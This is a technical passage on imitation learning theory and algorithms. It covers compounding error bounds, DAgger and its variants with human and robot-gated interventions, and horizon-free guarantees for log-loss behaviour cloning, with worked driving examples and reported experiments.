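Pomerleau had recognised the problem in practice two decades before these proofs, while training ALVINN to drive a van. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990), he observed that a person who drives down the centre of the road never shows the network how to steer back to the centre, which it will sometimes need to do when it drives.

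Pomerleau's remedy was to generate the missing examples. For each camera image, software created 14 more, showing the road as it would look if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to six degrees. Because the camera's position was known, the software could produce these images using perspective geometry. It also changed the steering label for each one, assuming that the right command was the one that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been steering towards, a fixed distance ahead. Pomerleau's 1991 version used only sideways shifts, seven in each direction, in steps of 0.25 metres.

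These images add new states to the training set, which importance weighting can't do. But the method needs a way to work out what the learner would see in those states and what the expert would do there. Simple geometry is enough for a van slightly off centre on an empty road, but it can't predict how other drivers would react if the van drifted into their lane.

The shifted images also did not help with some changes that the network's own steering had not caused. Pomerleau trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left.

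### A worst case for a given error rate

The quadratic bound covers every learner with a given ε, but those learners can perform very differently. With a horizon of 100 and an ε of 0.001, as before, the bound is an average loss of 10 points. A learner that takes a disastrous wrong turn at the first step of one drive in ten loses that much. The learner that guessed wrong about snow, which falls on one drive in a thousand, has the same ε but loses at most 0.1 points on average, because all its other drives go exactly as the expert's would.

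The effect of a mistake also depends on the environment. Many mistakes are harmless, such as a slightly late turn on a wide road, and the effects of others soon fade. Bagnell suggests treating H as a measure of how long one mistake's effects can last, which may be much shorter than the whole drive. Whether the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes matters especially when the expert can help during training.

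The bound also doesn't show that every offline method must suffer a quadratic loss. It starts from a policy whose ε is already known, whereas an offline method starts from n demonstrations and can choose among all the policies in its class. The examples above don't prove that no method could do better with the same demonstrations. In the three-state example, one demonstration is enough to reveal the right action in the first state, and a learner that memorised what the expert did there and in the second state would lose nothing.

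## Does training on the learner's own states restore the guarantee?

Training on the states the learner itself reaches can give an error bound that grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square. This requires an expert who can label those states and recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss. It also requires a policy class in which a single policy does well on all the states collected during training.

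### The cost of one mistake

The H²ε bound measures ε on the expert's states. Suppose instead that ε is the average probability, over the learner's own states, that the learner disagrees with the expert. Ross and colleagues proved that

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ μHε

Here μ is the *recoverability* of the task, meaning the most return that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

The proof hands the wheel from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Let J_t be the expected return of a drive in which the learner steers for the first t steps and the expert steers for the rest. J_0 is then the expert's return and J_H is the learner's, so the gap between them is a sum of H small changes:

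J(π*) − J(π) = (J_0 − J_1) + (J_1 − J_2) + … + (J_{H−1} − J_H)

In the drives behind J_{t−1} and J_t, the learner steers up to step t − 1, so both drives reach step t with the learner's distribution of states. At step t the expert steers one car and the learner steers the other, and from step t + 1 the expert steers both. If the learner chooses the expert's action at step t, the two drives have the same expected return. Otherwise the learner's action lowers the expected return by at most μ. The difference is therefore at most μ · εₜ, where εₜ is the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at step t of its own trajectory. These probabilities add up to Hε, so summing the differences over all steps gives the bound.

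Suppose a car earns one point for each step in its lane, and after a wrong turn onto a wide shoulder, the expert needs three steps to return. Then μ is 3. With H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the learner loses at most 0.3 points, and doubling H only doubles this bound.

On the cliff road, a wrong turn at the first step loses all 100 points, so μ is 100 and the bound is 10 points, the same as H²ε. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their lemma does not improve the bound in such cases. They expect μ to be small when the expert can return, within a few steps, to roughly the states it would otherwise have been in.

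The lemma says nothing about how to find a policy with a low error on its own states, which change whenever the policy does.

### Changing the policy gradually

*Forward training*, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, avoids this problem by training a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 1 learns from the expert's actions in the initial states. It then acts for one step, the expert labels the states it reaches, and the policy for step 2 learns from those labels. The earlier policies are all fixed before the policy for step t is trained, so its training states come from exactly the distribution it will meet in use. Each step is therefore an ordinary i.i.d. problem to which ERM's guarantee applies. But a 600-step drive needs 600 policies, trained in order, and the car can't complete a drive until the last one is ready.

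Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, had already proposed a method that uses the same policy at every step and changes it a little at a time. Their algorithm, SEARN, predicts the parts of a structured output one by one, such as the letters of a handwritten word. It starts from a policy that simply reads the right answers from the training labels. Each round then has three stages:

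- Run the current policy on the training examples. At each position, try every possible label, let the current policy complete the sequence, and record how much worse the result is than with the best label.
- Train a classifier to choose labels with low recorded costs.
- Mix the classifier into the policy. At each decision, the new policy uses the classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise.

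After enough rounds the policy rarely consults the training labels, and SEARN removes that part altogether.

The mixing has to be slow because the classifier learned from states that the old policy reached. If β is small, the classifier seldom makes more than one decision in a sequence, so the states hardly change. The proof uses β = 1/H³ and 2H³ · log H rounds, which is about 2,100 rounds for an eight-letter word and 9.2 million for a 100-step drive. Daumé and colleagues call these settings pessimistic, and in practice they chose β using held-out data.

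Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper also describes SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), which uses a similar mixture for imitation. At first the expert makes every decision. Each round trains a new policy to copy the expert on the states that the current mixture reaches, then gives that policy a share of the decisions. After n rounds the expert still makes a fraction (1 − α)ⁿ of the decisions, or 12% after 20 rounds with α = 0.1. SMILe then drops the expert and rescales the other shares. The theory requires on the order of H² log H rounds, far fewer than for SEARN. SMILe's drawback is that the finished policy picks at random, at every step, among all the trained policies, some of which are bad.

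### DAgger

Ross and colleagues wanted a single policy that behaves consistently and doesn't take millions of rounds to train. Their algorithm is called DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation:

```
D ← empty dataset
π₁ ← any policy in Π
for i = 1 to N:
    drive m trajectories; at each step the expert steers
        with probability βᵢ, and πᵢ steers otherwise
    ask the expert for the right action in every state visited
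    add these state-action pairs to D
    πᵢ₊₁ ← the policy in Π with the lowest average loss on D
return the πᵢ that performs best in validation
```

In the simplest version, the expert has control throughout the first round (β₁ = 1) and the learner has control in every later round, so the first round is behaviour cloning. Every later round is still ERM with the same loss and training code, but the dataset now includes the learner's own states.

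The i.i.d. theorem doesn't cover this dataset, because each batch of states depends on a policy trained on the earlier batches. Ross and colleagues used the theory of *online learning* instead. In each round i, the learner commits to a policy πᵢ, then finds out the loss function ℓᵢ and incurs a loss of ℓᵢ(πᵢ). One strategy, *follow-the-leader*, picks the policy with the lowest total loss over the rounds so far.

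DAgger is follow-the-leader with the loss function

ℓᵢ(π) = E[ ℓ(s, π) ], for s from the state distribution of πᵢ

Minimising the average loss on D is equivalent to minimising ℓ₁(π) + … + ℓᵢ(π), apart from sampling error and any steps where the expert chose the action.

The *average regret*, γ_N, is the learner's average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

γ_N = (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) − ε_N, where ε_N = min over π in Π of (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π)

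With a no-regret procedure, γ_N shrinks towards 0 as N grows. This is useful because ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the loss of πᵢ on its own states, which is the quantity in the lemma. The N policies have an average own-state loss of ε_N + γ_N, so at least one of them does no worse than that. If the loss is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, that policy satisfies

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ μH · (ε_N + γ_N)

The regret shrinks quickly if the loss is *strongly convex*, which roughly means that it curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. After many rounds, each new round then moves the minimum only slightly, so γ_N falls roughly as 1/N. About μH rounds, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to reduce μHγ_N to a constant.

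Without such a condition, follow-the-leader can fail. Suppose Π contains only two policies, and each is wrong in nearly all the states it reaches but right in nearly all the states the other reaches. Follow-the-leader alternates between them and has a loss near 1 in every round. Either policy, held fixed, would be wrong on only about half of the collected states, so the average regret stays near 0.5 however long training lasts.

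The argument so far assumes unlimited driving in each round. With only m trajectories per round, each one still gives an unbiased estimate of πᵢ's loss on its own states, because πᵢ is fixed before the new trajectories are collected. For a loss between 0 and 1, the limited data add √(2 · log(1/δ) / (mN)) to the bound on that loss. Reducing this term to 1/H for a one-minute drive, with δ = 0.05, takes about 2.2 million trajectories in total. Ross and colleagues suggest that a finer analysis might reduce the total to order H · log(H/δ), which would be thousands.

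### The best single policy

The DAgger bound contains ε_N, the loss of the best single policy on all the states collected during training. If the policy class contains a deterministic expert, ε_N is zero for the 0-1 loss, because the expert makes no mistakes in any state. Otherwise, ε_N can be much larger than behaviour cloning's error rate on the expert's states.

Suppose some policy errs in 0.1% of states on the road, but 20% of the collected states are off the road because the car often ended up in a field in the early rounds. If the best available policy errs in 20% of those off-road states, ε_N is about 0.041. On the road with the wide shoulder, where μ is 3 and H is 100, the DAgger bound is then about 12 points even with no regret, which is higher than the H²ε bound of 10 for a cloned policy with an error of 0.1%.

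Both figures are upper limits, so they don't show that DAgger would drive worse. But a policy class with limited capacity may have to give up some accuracy on the road to fit the expert's actions in the field, and the field states from early rounds stay in D after the learner has stopped visiting them. Letting the expert steer part of the time in the first few rounds reduces the number of such states. Theorists call interactive learning *agnostic* when the policy class need not contain the expert.

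### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a handwriting task, all with linear policies.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the policy steered a kart using an image of the screen shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person supplied the steering labels, and each of the 20 rounds added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. As in Bagnell's video-game example, behaviour cloning did not improve with more data. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The kart was trained and tested on the same track, so the experiment tests recovery from mistakes more than driving in new places.

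Super Mario Bros. was a harder test of generalisation, because the game generated new stages at random. The expert was a near-optimal planning program with access to the game's internal state, and the learner chose which of four buttons to press. Stages were between 4,200 and 4,300 units long on average. DAgger's policy travelled an average of 2,980 units when the expert steered only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share of the steering halved each round. DAgger beat SMILe, and it beat SEARN at every mixing rate the team tried.

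The cloned policy did much worse than any of these, largely because Mario got stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right next to one. Letting the planner steer some of the time may have helped slightly for the same reason. In the early rounds of the simplest version, many of the new examples showed Mario stuck in one place, whereas the planner, when it steered, would free him and then collect more varied data.

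In the handwriting task, the learner read about 6,600 words one letter at a time. A classifier that looked at each letter by itself got 82% of letters right. A cloned policy that also took the previous letter as input, and was always given the correct one in training, got 83.6%. DAgger, which trained on the learner's own previous guesses, reached 85.5%. Errors compound much less here than in the games because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the next letter the same. SEARN matched DAgger on this task even when it replaced its whole policy every round, although doing so had made it unstable in Mario.

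### Weighing mistakes by their cost

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, point out that this can favour a terrible policy. Suppose one policy drives a car off a cliff at the first step, then goes straight on at the bottom, as the expert would from there. It disagrees with the expert once in 100 steps. Another policy stays on the road but turns slightly late five times, which doesn't reduce its return. DAgger's loss is 0.01 for the first policy and 0.05 for the second, so DAgger would choose the policy that drives off the cliff.

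Their remedy is AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which replaces the expert's label with the expert's future return. On each drive, the learner steers up to a random step and then tries some action. The expert takes over for the rest of the drive, and the algorithm records the total reward from that step on. The learner then trains on the data from all rounds to choose actions with high recorded returns. In the cliff example, the first policy now has an average loss of about one point per step and the second has none.

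The guarantee no longer contains μ, because the loss already measures how much each mistake reduces the return. Suppose the best single policy in Π loses an average of c points per step compared with taking the best action in each collected state and then letting the expert continue. After enough rounds of a no-regret procedure, the learner's return is at most Hc below the expert's.

Collecting this information takes a lot of work from the expert, who has to finish a whole drive, or at least estimate how it would have gone, for each action the learner tries. If the expert labels states only with actions, as in DAgger, one drive gives a label for every step.

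AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert can do something that no policy in Π can. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. The expert can follow the short road easily, so the recorded returns are better for that road. If no policy in Π can stay on it, the learner may go off a cliff, even though Π contains policies that could take the safe road. SEARN avoids this in principle, because it measures costs by letting the current policy finish the sequence, but its users often substitute the expert's costs to save computation.

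*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) adapts AggreVaTe to neural networks by following the gradient of its loss, which removes the need to store all the old data and refit to it each round. The loss isn't convex in a network's parameters, so the original guarantee no longer applies. In simulated robot control and sentence parsing, the trained networks still matched the expert, and sometimes outperformed it when the expert was suboptimal. They can outperform it because AggreVaTe rewards any action that leads to a higher return than the expert's choice, whereas DAgger counts such an action as a mistake.

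### How many labels does interaction save?

All these methods ask more of the expert than a set of recorded demonstrations does. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, compare the methods by the number of states the expert labels. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round, in a state drawn at random from the learner's latest drive. If Π contains the expert and the expert is deterministic, then after N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

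J(π*) − J(π) ≤ μH · ( log|Π| + 2 · log(1/δ) ) / N

A demonstration supplies H labels at once. Li and Zhang's best bound for behaviour cloning with N labels is of order RH · log|Π| / N, which is sharper than H²ε. The interactive bound has μ in place of R. If a label on request costs C times as much as a label in a demonstration, interaction has the better guarantee for the same total cost when C is well below R/μ. This ratio is about 33 on the 100-step road with the wide shoulder. On the cliff road it is 1, so the comparison gives no reason to use interaction there.

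Li and Zhang tested this on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 1,000 steps per run. On several tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gain was smaller on the easier tasks. They also propose WARM-STAGGER, which starts from ordinary demonstrations and collects labels afterwards, so that the expert doesn't have to correct an untrained learner.

The experts in these tests were trained neural networks, which can label an isolated state as easily as any other, but people find isolated states much harder to label.

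### Human experts

When a learner drives under DAgger, the person labelling its states turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this degrades the labels, because people steer by watching how the car responds and correcting. Letting the expert steer at randomly chosen steps may be no better, because the person then feels a lag between turning the wheel and seeing the effect, and may overcorrect, as pilots sometimes do when an aircraft's control system modifies their commands. DAgger also puts a partly trained policy in control of a real vehicle.

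In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), a person watches the learner drive, takes over when the car enters a dangerous situation, and keeps full control until the car is safe again. The algorithm adds only the person's actions during these takeovers to the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary vehicles. Each method started from the same cloned policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of the steering fell. The team suspects that the perceived lag degraded the labels. They then tested the policies on a real car among simulated obstacles. The cloned policy left the road six times and collided once in roughly a kilometre.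 DAgger's policy left the road once and collided once over a similar distance, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The team cautions that this is too little driving for firm conclusions.

DAgger's theorem doesn't cover HG-DAgger, because the person labels only some of the states the learner reaches. If the learner makes a small mistake and nobody takes over, the dataset gets no correction. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) adds that a long takeover can carry the system far from the states the policy would have visited, although human-gated methods tend to do well in experiments.

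HG-DAgger also needs a person who watches constantly and reacts quickly. *Robot-gated* methods instead use an automatic rule to decide when a person should take over. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) hands control to a person in novel or risky states. It detects novel states by training several copies of the policy on different samples of the data and measuring how much their actions differ. It treats a state as risky when a second network predicts a low chance of completing the task. A familiar state can still be risky, such as when a robot has to fit a ring over a peg. The user specifies how often the robot may request help, and the algorithm sets its thresholds to match.

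On a simulated version of the ring task, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for behaviour cloning. The cloned policy had received extra demonstrations to make up for the labels the interactive methods collected. Removing either the novelty rule or the risk rule lowered ThriftyDAgger's score to 49. ThriftyDAgger used more of the person's time than HG-DAgger, with about 44 human actions per successful training run against 20, because its takeovers lasted longer.

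The advantage in effort appeared when ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks per session and needed 7.9 takeovers, compared with 5.1 tasks and 10.6 takeovers with HG-DAgger. The ThriftyDAgger volunteers also played a memory game between requests.

Other triggers may suit other tasks. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) describes a robot that calls for help when the forces it measures differ from those it predicted. Any such rule can fail to trigger a call when the robot needs help. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but that withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe.

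An expert watching the robot may still take over late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the expert takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid the tree but not how to avoid drifting. In a simulated humanoid task, with an automated expert and datasets of equal size, HG-DAgger earned a reward of about 4,170 when takeovers were prompt and 3,340 when they were late.

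In Zhu and colleagues' remedy, the expert rates how late each takeover was on a four-point scale after it happens. The algorithm then learns a cost function that gives higher values to stretches of driving that ended in a takeover than to comparable stretches that didn't, and it trains the policy both to copy the expert and to avoid actions that this function scores as high-cost. In a simulated highway task with human experts, the share of runs that ended in a crash or off the road fell from 85% with HG-DAgger to 34%, and the average distance rose from 510 to 928 units. The gain depends on honest ratings, since the distance dropped to 706 when the team replaced them with the lateness it had asked the experts to aim for. At a simulated road junction, its policy crashed slightly less often than HG-DAgger's but completed the turn no more often.

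## Is the quadratic penalty unavoidable without interaction?

The quadratic penalty can be avoided without interaction when the policy class contains the expert, the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner uses one policy at every step. Under these conditions, the upper bound on behaviour cloning's loss grows only in proportion to the reward range R. The penalty remains for a learner that has to learn the right actions separately for every time step, and in the worst case even asking the expert for help doesn't remove it.

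### Learning every state and step separately

The H²ε bound takes the per-step error ε as given. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied how the loss depends on the number of demonstrations in the *tabular* setting. This setting has a finite number |S| of states, and what the expert does in one state reveals nothing about what it does in any other. The expert may also act differently in the same state at different steps, so the learner has a table of |S| · H entries to fill in, one for each combination of state and step.

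Behaviour cloning copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the demonstrations and chooses arbitrary actions in the rest. If the expert is deterministic, the copied actions are all correct, so the learner can make mistakes only in states that the demonstrations don't cover.

Gaps matter little on average, because a state that the expert often visits is unlikely to be missing from the data. If the expert is in a certain state at step 30 with probability p, then all n demonstrations miss that entry with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The entry's expected contribution to the error at step 30 is at most p(1 − p)ⁿ, which never exceeds 4/(9n), whatever p is. Adding up the states gives an expected ε of at most 4|S|/(9n), and Ross and Bagnell's bound turns this into

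expected loss ≤ H²ε ≤ 4|S|H² / (9n)

With 50 states, 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the expected loss is at most about 22 points out of 100.

Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example doesn't show that the quadratic penalty is unavoidable, since a learner that memorises one demonstration loses nothing on it. Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a harder problem, on which every method has a loss of order |S|H²/n. It has one common state, many rare ones, and an absorbing state with zero reward. As long as the learner copies the expert, the environment draws each new state at random, and each rare state comes up with probability 1/(n + 1). Any other action puts the learner in the absorbing state for the rest of the run.

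With 50 rare states, two possible actions and 10,000 demonstrations, each rare state has a 37% chance of being missing from the data at a given step. At each step, a new run therefore has a 0.18% chance of reaching a state that is missing from the data for that step. The learner has to guess there, so it has a 0.09% chance per step of choosing the wrong action. On average, it loses about 4.5 points over 100 steps and about 17 over 200.

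Letting the learner query the expert during n runs doesn't help here. A learner that departs from the expert's action falls into the absorbing state, where it can learn nothing more about the other states. It learns most by following the expert throughout, which gives it the same data as a demonstration. DAgger and its relatives therefore can't improve on behaviour cloning's H² penalty in the worst case, although Rajaraman and colleagues also show that a learner who knows the environment's dynamics can.

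### When the expert can recover

The absorbing state makes this problem rather extreme. A driver who drifts out of lane can normally steer back, and the recoverability μ from the previous section measures how much one such mistake reduces the return. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues asked whether a small μ removes the quadratic penalty in a follow-up paper, *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*.

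It does for interactive learners. Their method resembles DAgger with one trajectory per round, but the finished learner picks one of the n resulting policies at random. On the states it visits, the learner disagrees with the expert with probability of order |S|/n. The lemma of Ross and colleagues multiplies this probability by μH, so the loss is of order μ|S|H/n. Once n is at least |S|H, no interactive method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

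An offline learner still faces a worst-case loss of order |S|H²/n, even when μ is 1. Recoverability describes what the expert could do after a mistake, which the demonstrations may never show.

In a hypothetical driving task, only one of a thousand combinations of gear, throttle and steering gets a car out of a ditch. The expert knows the combination and gets out at once, so a wrong turn loses only a point or two if the expert then takes over. But the expert never drives into the ditch, so a cloned policy has no example of how to get out. If it tries combinations at random, it will probably still be there 100 steps later. An interactive learner that lands in the ditch can query the expert for the right combination.

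This was the first clear proof that interaction can reduce the worst-case loss. It offers a reason why DAgger works in practice, but it covers learners that treat every state and step separately, which few practical systems do. NVIDIA's steering network, for example, uses the same parameters on every frame.

### Counting whole trajectories

For a finite policy class, a short argument gives a bound without the second factor of H. Suppose every policy in Π is deterministic and Π contains the expert. The expert fits all n demonstrations perfectly, so behaviour cloning picks a policy that also does.

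Now call a policy's *trajectory error*, p, the probability that it disagrees with the expert at least once during a new trajectory that the expert drives. The earlier proof that bounded ε works for p as well, since a policy with a trajectory error above t fits all n demonstrations with probability below (1 − t)ⁿ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≤ log(|Π|/δ) / n

The right-hand side is the same as in the bound on ε, but here it bounds the probability of making any mistake on a whole trajectory, which is much stronger than bounding the average error per step.

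If the learner would make no mistakes on a trajectory, it drives exactly as the expert does and earns the same reward. If it would make at least one, it loses at most R. Therefore:

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon doesn't appear in the bound. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the trajectory error is at most 0.17%. If a drive earns one point on arrival, the expected loss is at most 0.0017 points, however many steps the drive takes. If a 600-step drive earns a point at every step, R is 600 and the expected loss is at most about 1 point.

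The standard argument through ε gives a far weaker bound from the same data. It first uses ε ≤ p, so ε is also at most 0.0017, and then applies the union bound over steps, p ≤ Hε. Together, these steps replace p with Hp. Multiplying by R = H gives a bound of about 605 points, which is vacuous because a drive can earn at most 600.

Both steps of that chain are correct, but they can't both be tight for the same policy. The first is tight only if every trajectory that contains a mistake has one at every time step, and the second only if no trajectory contains more than one mistake.

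ERM quickly rules out the policies that come close to losing H²ε. For example, two policies can both have an ε of 0.001 on 600-step drives. One is wrong on every frame of one drive in a thousand, when it snows. The other makes one mistake, at a random step, on 60% of its drives. The second policy is much more dangerous on a road beside a cliff, where it would go over the edge on most drives. But it is also easy to detect, since its chance of fitting even 20 demonstrations is about one in 90 million, compared with 98% for the first policy.

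In the earlier example of 600-step drives, guaranteeing a loss of at most 30 points through the H²ε bound took around 200,000 demonstrations. With the direct argument, about 340 are enough, and we don't have to assume that the expert can recover from any mistake.

### Log loss and whole trajectories

Neural networks usually output probabilities, so the class isn't made up of deterministic policies. Foster and colleagues extended the result to behaviour cloning with the log loss.

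Their analysis treats this as maximum likelihood over whole trajectories. A trajectory's probability also includes the environment's factors, but these are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy makes the demonstrations most likely.

Let q be the probability that a policy takes the expert's action at every step of a given demonstration:

q = π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_H | s_H)

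The total log loss on that demonstration is −log q. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9999 at each of 600 steps has a total log loss of 0.06, so it would copy the whole drive with probability 94%.

Since 1 − q is never more than −log q, the chance of departing from the expert is at most the expected total log loss. But a low log loss on the training data doesn't guarantee a low expected log loss. If a policy gives zero probability to an action the expert takes on one drive in a million, its expected log loss is infinite, even though it behaves almost perfectly.

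Foster and colleagues therefore use the *Hellinger distance*, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and stays finite. For the distributions that the learner and the expert produce over trajectories τ, its square is

D² = Σ ( √p_π(τ) − √p_π*(τ) )², summed over all trajectories

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when no trajectory is possible under both.

Maximum likelihood keeps this distance small for much the same reason that ERM eliminates bad deterministic policies. Fix a policy at distance D from the expert. On a trajectory that the expert drives, the ratio √(p_π(τ)/p_π*(τ)) has an expected value of 1 − D²/2. Over n independent demonstrations, the expected product of these ratios is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). To be chosen over the expert, the policy has to make the data at least as likely as the expert does, so its product must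 be at least 1. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, the probability of this is also at most exp(−nD²/2). The union bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

This step doesn't require the expert to be deterministic. The next one, which turns the distance into a loss of reward, does.

### The same disagreement from either side

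The key to Foster and colleagues' proof is to measure error by ρ, the probability that the learner and a deterministic expert disagree at least once on a trajectory. This probability is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving.

To see why, suppose the learner and the expert drive on two copies of the same road with the same random events, as in the proof of the quadratic bound. They are in the same states until they first disagree, so if the first disagreement on the expert's drive is at step 40, the first on the learner's drive is too. The learner may then make hundreds more mistakes in states the expert never visits, but those don't change whether it has made at least one.

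This symmetry applies only to whether any disagreement occurs. The average number of disagreements per drive can still be much larger on the learner's states than on the expert's, so earlier proofs that used averages had to treat the two separately.

On the expert's drives, ρ is the expected value of 1 − q. For a deterministic expert, D² is twice the expected value of 1 − √q. Since 1 − q = (1 − √q)(1 + √q), and the second factor is at most 2, ρ is at most D². The learner earns the same reward as the expert on every drive without a disagreement, and loses at most R on the others, so

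J(π*) − J(π) ≤ Rρ ≤ R · D²

Foster and colleagues state the final result with somewhat looser constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, behaviour cloning with the log loss has

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

For a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this limits the loss to 1.4% of R, or about 8.4 points on the 600-step drive with a point at every step. The direct argument for deterministic policies gave a limit of 1 point, but the log-loss bound also covers policies that output probabilities.

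Real-valued parameters make the class infinite, so a *covering number* replaces |Π|. This is the number of policies needed to approximate every policy in the class to a chosen accuracy, and it serves the same purpose as the VC dimension did in classification.

Both bounds are stated in terms of the number of trajectories, so "no dependence on the horizon" means that the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with their length, provided the reward range stays fixed. The total amount of driving still grows, because each demonstration is longer.

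### Where the second factor of H comes from

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound still holds, so it must describe problems in which something else grows with H. The answer is log|Π|.

In the tabular setting, a deterministic policy chooses one of |A| actions for each of |S| · H entries. There are |A|^(|S|H) such policies, and therefore

log|Π| = |S| · H · log|A|

With R = H, the direct bound becomes |S|H² · log|A| / n, ignoring the δ term. This matches Rajaraman and colleagues' result except for the factor log|A|. One factor of H is the reward that a mistake can lose, and the other is the number of steps, since the learner has to learn the right actions separately at each one.

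With *parameter sharing*, the learner uses one policy at every step, so the table has |S| entries. This reduces log|Π| to |S| · log|A|, and the loss grows as H instead of H². With 50 states, four actions, 600 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, separate policies have a log|Π| of about 41,600, and the bound is too large to be informative. A shared policy has a log|Π| of about 69, which limits the loss to about 4.3 points out of 600.

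In the problem that produced the quadratic lower bound, a rare state had a 37% chance of being missing from the data at step 30, and the learner couldn't use what the expert did in that state at step 31. If the expert's action in a state doesn't depend on the step, one appearance at any step shows the learner what to do. On 100-step runs, the chance that a rare state appears in none of the demonstrations is then about e^(−100), and the learner loses practically nothing.

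Rajaraman and colleagues had already found this difference for linear experts in their follow-up paper. These experts score each action with a weighted sum of d features and choose the action with the highest score. The paper's bound for behaviour cloning is of order dH²/n, up to logarithms, if every step has its own weights, but falls to order dH/n if all steps share the same weights. They obtained the smaller bound by treating a sequence of H states as one input and the sequence of H actions as its label, so that a single classifier had to get the whole sequence right. Foster and colleagues' analysis extends this idea beyond linear experts and shows that the ordinary log loss is enough.

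Parameter sharing seems a reasonable assumption for driving, since the right response to a bend rarely depends on whether it comes at the 30th or the 31st second. It also holds for any language model that applies the same network to every token. But a longer task can require a more complicated policy even when the parameters are shared. For example, a drive across a country includes motorways, mountain roads and city centres that a drive around the block may not. The theorem allows the loss to grow then, because the learner needs a larger policy class.

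### A limit that applies to interaction too

If R grows with the horizon H, the offline bound still grows in proportion to H. Interaction can't remove this dependence on H in general, even when every mistake is easy to correct.

The earlier snow example shows why. It snows on one drive in n, and two policies disagree on every snowy frame but nowhere else. Suppose that the wrong action in snow loses one point and has no effect on what happens next, so μ is 1. Whether the learner watches n demonstrations or drives n times with the expert beside it, there is a 37% chance that it never sees snow. It then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses H points on each later snowy drive. The expected loss is therefore about

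0.37 · ½ · (1/n) · H ≈ 0.18 · H/n

The learner can't make it snow, so querying the expert doesn't help. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H/n for both offline and interactive methods, even with just two deterministic policies and a recoverability of 1. So without further assumptions, interaction can't improve on the H/n that log-loss behaviour cloning already achieves.

This is compatible with Li and Zhang's proof that their interactive method, STAGGER, beats behaviour cloning when mistakes are recoverable. The results differ because Foster and colleagues count trajectories, while Li and Zhang count the states that the expert labels.

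In the snow example, one labelled frame from a snowy drive is enough to identify the right policy. A demonstration of that drive labels 600 frames, so 599 are redundant. With STAGGER, the expert labels only one state per drive, so 6,000 labels cover 6,000 drives, while in behaviour cloning the same number of labels covers ten. With an equal number of drives, STAGGER has no advantage in this example.

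Whether it is fairer to count trajectories or labels depends on the expert. A person who drives for a minute supplies 600 steering labels with little more effort than a single label would take, so the number of trajectories is the better measure of effort. For a doctor who must think for several minutes about each decision when reviewing a simulated patient's treatment, the number of labels matters more.

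### Experts who vary their actions

A single disagreement with a deterministic expert rules out a policy, but if the expert chooses at random, the learner has to estimate how often the expert takes each action. The same difference explains why classification has a 1/n rate in the realizable case and a slower rate in general.

Foster and colleagues show that the cost depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the return. At each step, compare the expected return after the action that the expert happened to take with the expected return before it made that choice. Write σ² for the sum over all steps of the average squared difference. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, log-loss behaviour cloning then has

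J(π*) − J(π) ≤ √( σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n ) + R · log(|Π|/δ) / n

For a deterministic expert, σ² is 0 and only the faster term remains.

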